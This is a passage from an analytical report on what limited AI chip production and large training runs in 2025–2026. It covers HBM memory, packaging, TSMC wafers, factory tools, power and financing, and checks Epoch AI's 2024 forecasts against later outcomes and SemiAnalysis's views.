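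TrendForce estimated that packaging supply was still about 20% short of demand early in 2026 and would be 10% short by the end of the year. This seems to conflict with Epoch AI's finding that the four designers used only 83% to 86% of capacity in the last three quarters of 2025. The figures may differ because TrendForce's gap includes phantom orders, while Epoch AI estimates actual use.

Power held back some companies in 2025. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel described it as that year's bottleneck when he interviewed Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis in March 2026, and Microsoft's Satya Nadella had already complained about chips he couldn't plug in. Both remarks are judgements rather than measurements, and they are compatible with a memory shortage in the same year, because memory limits how many chips the industry makes and power limits how many it can run.

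In 2025, as TSMC added packaging lines, HBM became a tighter limit on chip production than packaging. *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, SemiAnalysis, 2026) helps explain why the shortage has lasted. HBM needs about three times as much wafer area per bit as ordinary memory, and the ratio is heading towards four with HBM4. Memory makers used to accept this because HBM earned higher margins. By March 2026, ordinary memory had become so expensive that its margins were close to or above those on HBM, so suppliers had little reason to convert more wafers. A causal network therefore needs an arrow from the price of ordinary memory back to the supply of HBM.

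techsoda argues that the real limit in 2026 was certification. A memory maker can't sell HBM for a chip until the designer has approved it, and Nvidia approved HBM4 from three suppliers in June. Certification clearly affects how much each supplier sells. It is less convincing as a limit on world output, because all three suppliers had sold out and another approval wouldn't have produced more stacks.

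### Logic wafers and factory tools in 2026

In 2024 and 2025, AI chip designers could outbid phone makers for logic wafers. That became harder in 2026, when Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD were all moving to TSMC's 3-nanometre process. Chiam and colleagues at SemiAnalysis estimated in March that AI would take just under 60% of the process's output in 2026 and 86% in 2027. Epoch AI's figure of 11% for 2024 and 2025 isn't directly comparable, because it is a share of all leading-edge wafers and excludes the ordinary processors and network chips that SemiAnalysis includes.

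Phones are the main remaining source of extra wafers. Chiam and colleagues calculate that if phone makers gave up a quarter of their 437,000 wafers for 2026, TSMC could make about 700,000 more Rubin chips, provided enough memory and packaging were available. At Dylan Patel's figure of 55,000 wafers per gigawatt, the freed wafers would yield about two gigawatts of chips. He expected America to add about 20 gigawatts of capacity that year, so even a large cut in phone production would help only a little.

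TSMC's own statements also suggest a logic shortage. On an earnings call in 2026, its chief executive, C.C. Wei, said cloud companies had told him that "silicon from TSMC is a bottleneck" and that they had planned their power supplies years ahead, according to Stratechery's *TSMC Risk*. *TSMC says AI demand affecting supply* (Wang, 2026) reports that by June Wei was acknowledging that demand had outstripped supply. He also thought the strain extended to power, equipment and upstream suppliers, according to *TSMC says AI demand is straining the entire supply chain* (Chen, 2026). A chip manufacturer gains when investors believe that demand is strong, so these statements are weaker evidence than a measured share would be.

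TSMC CEO C.C. Wei told shareholders in June that he would keep prices stable (Morales, 2026, *TSMC CEO C.C. Wei says, 'It will be a long time'*), so a forecaster who looked only at prices would have found the memory shortage but missed the one in logic chips.

In December 2026, Wei complained that TSMC couldn't make enough wafers because the companies that make factory tools "did not give us enough tools" (Edser, 2026, *'They did not give us enough tools'*). He said this in front of the chief executives of ASML, Lam Research and Applied Materials (Shilov, 2026, *'Remember his face'*). Lam and Applied make machines that deposit and etch layers on the wafer, so the tool shortage may extend well beyond EUV.

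The backlog figures are weaker evidence of a shortage than they seem. HardverFokusz.hu's *Elfogyott a TSMC szabad gyártási kapacitása* (2026) cites unfilled orders of €38.8 billion at ASML and $15 billion at Applied Materials, but both figures are about a year old. Xinhua reports that ASML expects sales of €44 billion to €45 billion in 2026, so its backlog equals around ten months of sales. That isn't surprising for machines that take a year or more to deliver. ASML's October warning of a shortfall in 2027 and 2028 is better evidence, because it is recent and suppliers have some reason not to admit a shortfall.

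TSMC may share the blame. Its demand for equipment nearly doubled in six months, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC fab equipment demand nearly doubles in six months*. That gave toolmakers little time to respond. Chiam and colleagues add that TSMC's capital spending didn't pass its previous peak until 2025, although the AI boom began in late 2022.

Wei's explanation also conflicts with SemiAnalysis's. In March, Chiam and colleagues and Dylan Patel blamed a shortage of clean rooms, the dust-free halls that house the tools, and Patel expected this to remain the main limit through 2027. A shortage of clean rooms should leave tools waiting in storage, while a shortage of tools should leave finished halls empty, and both could be happening at different sites.

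The evidence for a shortage of substrates, the boards that chips sit on, is even weaker. Borecraft's *The AI bottleneck is spreading from chips to substrates, glass, and power*, a blog post drafted with AI, describes a shortage of T-glass, a glass cloth used in substrates, that may last into 2027. Epoch AI's component data can't confirm the shortage because Epoch AI groups substrates with power delivery and other parts in an "auxiliary" category and estimates only their cost.

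### What Epoch AI forecast in 2024

Epoch AI's August 2024 study estimated the largest training run that each of four constraints would allow by 2030.

| Constraint | Largest run (operations) | Supply behind the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Power | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ | 2 to 45 gigawatts, spread over several American sites |
| Chips | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ | 20 million to 400 million H100-equivalents for one run |
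| Data | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens |
| Latency | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² | The minimum time to process each batch of data |

Considering all four constraints together, Epoch AI concluded that a training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ operations would be feasible, roughly 400 times the size of Grok 4's. Power would bind first, followed by chips.

Power came first because the expected need was close to the expected supply. A training run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations is 5,000 times as large as the one for Meta's Llama 3.1, which needed 27 megawatts. Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as efficient, a switch to 8-bit arithmetic to double that, and runs to last three times as long. Together, these changes would reduce the power needed by a factor of 24, so the run would need about 200 times as much power as Llama 3.1, or roughly 6 gigawatts. Epoch AI also expected American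 data centres to grow from 40 to 90 gigawatts, with 60 going to uses other than AI. If the largest company had a third of the remaining 30 gigawatts and used 80% of its share for one run, it would have about 8 gigawatts.

For chips, the study assumed that output would grow by 30% to 100% a year, that each year's chips would be 44% more powerful than the previous year's, and that the largest training run would use about a quarter of the world's stock.

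The range for data is so wide because developers usually enlarge a model and its dataset together, which makes compute rise with the square of the data. A fiftyfold range in tokens therefore becomes a range of a few thousandfold in compute.

Latency limits the size of a training run because the run processes its batches one after another, and each takes some minimum time however many chips share the work. Epoch AI calculated that data centres spread across America would need at least 0.11 seconds to exchange results after each batch, so a 300-day run would have time for about 240 million batches. At 60 million tokens per batch, that is enough for a run of about 6 × 10³¹ operations, far more than power or chip supply would allow.

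### How that forecast has fared

The central forecast for power, that American AI data centres would reach 30 gigawatts in 2030, was much too low. The AI chips sold worldwide by the end of 2025 already needed about 30 gigawatts, and Patel estimates that over 70% of AI data centres are in America. If the country added 20 gigawatts in 2026, as he expected, it passed the 2030 figure about four years early.

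Epoch AI deliberately assumed that power supply would grow no faster than utilities and independent analysts predicted. It also noted that developers could build gas and solar plants in under two years and that power might be easier to expand than chip production, a caveat that has proved more accurate than its central estimate.

By late 2026, power had delayed some companies, but chips were probably the tighter limit worldwide. The study's claim about the largest training run in 2030 could still be right, but it is now less likely because the supply estimate behind it has already proved too low.

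The chip forecast was more accurate. Its assumptions imply that the computing power of new chips would grow 1.9× to 2.9× a year (1.30 × 1.44 to 2.00 × 1.44). The measured rate since 2024 is about 2.5×, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*.

The study was wrong about wafers, however. Epoch AI assumed that leading-edge production would grow by 5% to 20% a year and that AI would take about 20% of it, so wafers would hardly limit output by 2030. But production grew by about 50% from 2024 to 2025, and AI demand still absorbed most of TSMC's 3-nanometre capacity in 2026. Epoch AI had considered that AI chips might come to dominate the newest processes but left this out of its main forecast.

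The study's largest error may be in the share of the world's computing it assumes one run will get. It assumes a quarter of the world's chips for six months, or about 13% of a year's computing. All of OpenAI's final training runs together probably used 0.5% to 0.7% of the world's running compute, about a twentieth of that share. The largest run in 2030 could therefore fall far short of 2 × 10²⁹ operations even if power, chips, data and latency all allowed it. So far, the largest run is Grok 4's, at 5 × 10²⁶ operations, only slightly behind the study's trend, which implies about 8 × 10²⁶ for mid-2026.

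Data and latency remain untested as constraints, because Grok 4's run was over a hundred times smaller than the low end of either range. Soon after the study came out, *Data movement bottlenecks to large-scale model training* (2024) revised the estimate for latency. It found that moving data between chips could start to limit runs beyond 2 × 10²⁸ operations, a tenth of the size that Epoch AI had judged feasible. It projected that developers would reach that point in about three years, though much larger batches might remove the problem.

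### Forecasts for 2027 to 2030

| Forecast | Main assumption | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Memory limits AI chips through 2027 (Epoch AI) | New memory factories open too late to help | HBM prices fall and stocks rise in 2027 while chip output is still growing |
| EUV tools become the main limit by 2028 or 2029 (Patel) | Chipmakers have enough clean rooms by then, and demand keeps growing fast | EUV tools stand idle in 2028 and 2029, or ASML's order book shrinks |
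| Power limits the largest runs by 2030 (Epoch AI) | Supply grows about as fast as utilities predict | Data centres keep adding power much faster than that |
| Power isn't the main limit in America (Patel) | Companies can get permits for expensive on-site generation | Several large companies have finished chips and no power for them |
| Investors slow the expansion | Revenue grows too slowly to justify the spending | Spending plans keep rising and customers fill the new data centres |

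The case for a long memory shortage is fairly strong, because most new memory factories aren't due to start production before 2028. Memory per chip is also growing. Chiam and colleagues report that it rises by half from Nvidia's Blackwell chips to Rubin and then about fourfold with Rubin Ultra.

Weak sales of phones and PCs could free some memory production capacity for HBM. Chiam and colleagues estimate that a 25% fall in shipments would release memory equal, in bits, to almost 80% of 2026 HBM demand. But HBM takes three to four times as much wafer area per bit, so the same wafers would supply only 20% to 27% of that demand. Their main forecast is a fall of 10% to 15%, which they think memory makers have already planned for.

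*Beyond the Memory Cycle* (Howell, 2026) describes the opposite risk, overcapacity later. Both forecasts could be right if the shortage lasts until the new factories open and demand then falls short of expectations.

The EUV forecast depends on the tool calculations in the lithography section, and a change in memory design could weaken it. Memory makers plan to start stacking memory cells vertically around the end of this decade or early in the next. Patel expects this "3D DRAM" to store far more bits per EUV exposure, which would free EUV tools for making logic chips. Memory makers would also have to refit their factories, so the change probably won't help much before 2030.

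Patel expected clean rooms to bind first and tools to bind only from 2028 or 2029. Wei's complaint casts doubt on that timing. If TSMC really had clean rooms waiting for tools in late 2026, Patel's order was wrong, or at least too simple.

### Power and permits

Forecasters disagree most about power. In its 2024 study, Epoch AI listed delays that money can't easily shorten. The wait for a grid connection is five years, new transmission lines typically take about ten, and electrical transformers take up to two. Political opposition can block power plants and gas pipelines, and the big cloud companies' climate pledges discourage them from using gas.

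Epoch AI's later work also emphasized power. In April 2025, it projected that the leading AI supercomputer of 2030 would need 9 gigawatts and cost $200 billion, according to PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030*. Epoch AI thought companies would probably find the chips and money but might not find enough power. In a white paper with EPRI, the power industry's research institute, it estimated that the largest training runs in 2030 would draw 4 to 16 gigawatts.

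Dylan Patel answers that companies can avoid the grid by generating electricity on site with aircraft turbines, ship engines, fuel cells, or solar panels and batteries. He expects about half of the capacity added near the end of the decade to work this way. On-site power costs more, but he estimates that doubling the price of power raises the cost of running an H100 only from $1.40 to about $1.50 an hour.

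He also sees spare capacity in the grid, because utilities size it for demand on the hottest days. If batteries or backup plants covered those peaks, data centres could use roughly another 20% of the grid's capacity of about a terawatt, or around 200 gigawatts. He admits that the regulation is difficult.

Permits are an obstacle in some places. Elon Musk's xAI had enough trouble getting them in Memphis that it built a power plant across the state border. Dylan Patel argues that Texas and other states with few restrictions have plenty of room, and that the federal government has made air pollution permits easier to get. Labour could be harder to get than permits. The data centre in Abilene, Texas, had about 5,000 workers for 1.2 gigawatts, according to Dwarkesh Patel, so building 100 gigawatts at once would take over 400,000. America has around 800,000 electricians. Dylan Patel calls labour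 a huge constraint, but expects companies to reduce the need for it by assembling more of each data centre in factories abroad.

Patel's argument is convincing for 2026. Cooling and other losses raise the power needed for 20 gigawatts of servers to between 24 and 26 gigawatts. America has built at about that rate before, adding an average of 25 gigawatts of gas capacity a year between 2000 and 2010. But if the power needed for new AI chips kept almost doubling each year, it would reach 76 gigawatts worldwide in 2028. With 70% of the chips in America, the country would need about 66 gigawatts of new supply that year, including losses. He cites hundreds of gigawatts of equipment orders as evidence that this is possible, but orders can include duplicates, and a delivered generator may still need a permit.

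### Whether the money lasts

Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* concludes that growth can continue to 2030 and lists investor sentiment and tight regulation among the most credible reasons it might slow. At Patel's price of $50 billion per gigawatt, 76 gigawatts would cost $3.8 trillion. Filling data centres with the 200 gigawatts of chips that all the world's EUV tools could make would cost $10 trillion a year, about a sixth of the $60 trillion that Epoch AI estimates the world pays its workers annually. Suppliers could cut their prices, since much of the $50 billion is profit, but a lack of finance could easily limit growth before a shortage of EUV tools does.

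The case for continued spending is that AI might do enough of the world's work to pay for it, and recent demand has been strong. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute in the third quarter of 2026, and its spending was growing about fourfold a year. In May, Luke Emberson and Jaime Sevilla, also of Epoch AI, found that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply them. Such a shortage keeps prices high, so it doesn't show what customers would pay once supply catches up.

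### World limits and local limits

Some of these disagreements disappear once forecasters specify the outcome they are predicting. Epoch AI's power forecasts are about the largest training run or the largest supercomputer, while Patel's chip forecasts are about world production. Both can be right, because a developer may be unable to find 9 gigawatts in one place even if the world has enough power for every chip.

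A local power shortage reduces the world's running compute only if companies cannot install the chips elsewhere. Northern Virginia, the largest data-centre hub, had about 5 gigawatts of capacity in 2024, and Epoch AI expected about 10 by 2030. If power runs short there, companies can install chips in Texas, or in Australia, Malaysia, Indonesia or India, where Patel reports rapid construction. Moving a project takes time, so a local shortage still causes delays. TSMC's customers have fewer alternatives when wafers run short, because Intel and Samsung make far fewer leading-edge chips.

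Individual companies also hit limits that the industry doesn't. In Patel's account, suppliers doubted that OpenAI could pay and refused to sign deals with it for about four months, relenting after it raised $110 billion. Anthropic ran short because it had committed to too little computing power before its revenue surged. Google asked TSMC for more wafers after most of the 2026 supply was taken, and TSMC could offer only 5% to 10% more. These limits came from money, contracts and timing, and a model of world chip production would not show them as bottlenecks.

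### The models' track record

Forecasters did best with shortages that had already begun. Epoch AI's 2024 study correctly named packaging and HBM as the main near-term limits on chip production, but TSMC's expansion plans and the HBM shortage were already public. Epoch AI expected the two supplies to grow at similar rates, so it did not predict that memory would overtake packaging as the bottleneck a few months later.

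Epoch AI's component accounts identified that shift only in 2026, about a year after it happened, so they are mainly useful for explaining it.

SemiAnalysis may have foreseen the memory shortage. Dylan Patel says his firm was warning about it in 2024, before prices rose, on the causal argument that models that think at length have to keep more text in memory. This is his own account of his firm's success. The firm's estimate that AI will take 86% of 3-nanometre output in 2027 is easier to test, because it gives a number and a date. If the share is much lower, the model was wrong.

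In May 2026, Epoch AI expected advanced logic to become a more serious bottleneck over the next few years. Two months later, Chen reported that Nvidia and others were already facing shortages of it, so the bottleneck Epoch AI predicted arrived sooner than it had expected. The 2024 study did not predict this shift. Epoch AI tracks three components, and substrates, which may also be in short supply, are not among them.

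Patel argues that a bottleneck moves to whatever takes longest to expand, because buyers fix the quicker problems first. The sequence of bottlenecks since 2023 roughly fits this pattern, because TSMC could expand packaging faster than anyone could build new memory and logic factories. Power is the exception, because grid connections take even longer, but companies avoided part of the delay by generating power on site. A modeller should therefore consider how long both the usual method and the quickest workable substitute take.

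These successful predictions came from counts of capacity, knowledge of construction times and arguments about what new chips would need, not from a network with elasticities on its arrows. *GATE* and the EA Crux Project's sketch have no separate nodes for memory and packaging, so neither could have predicted the constraint shifting from one to the other.
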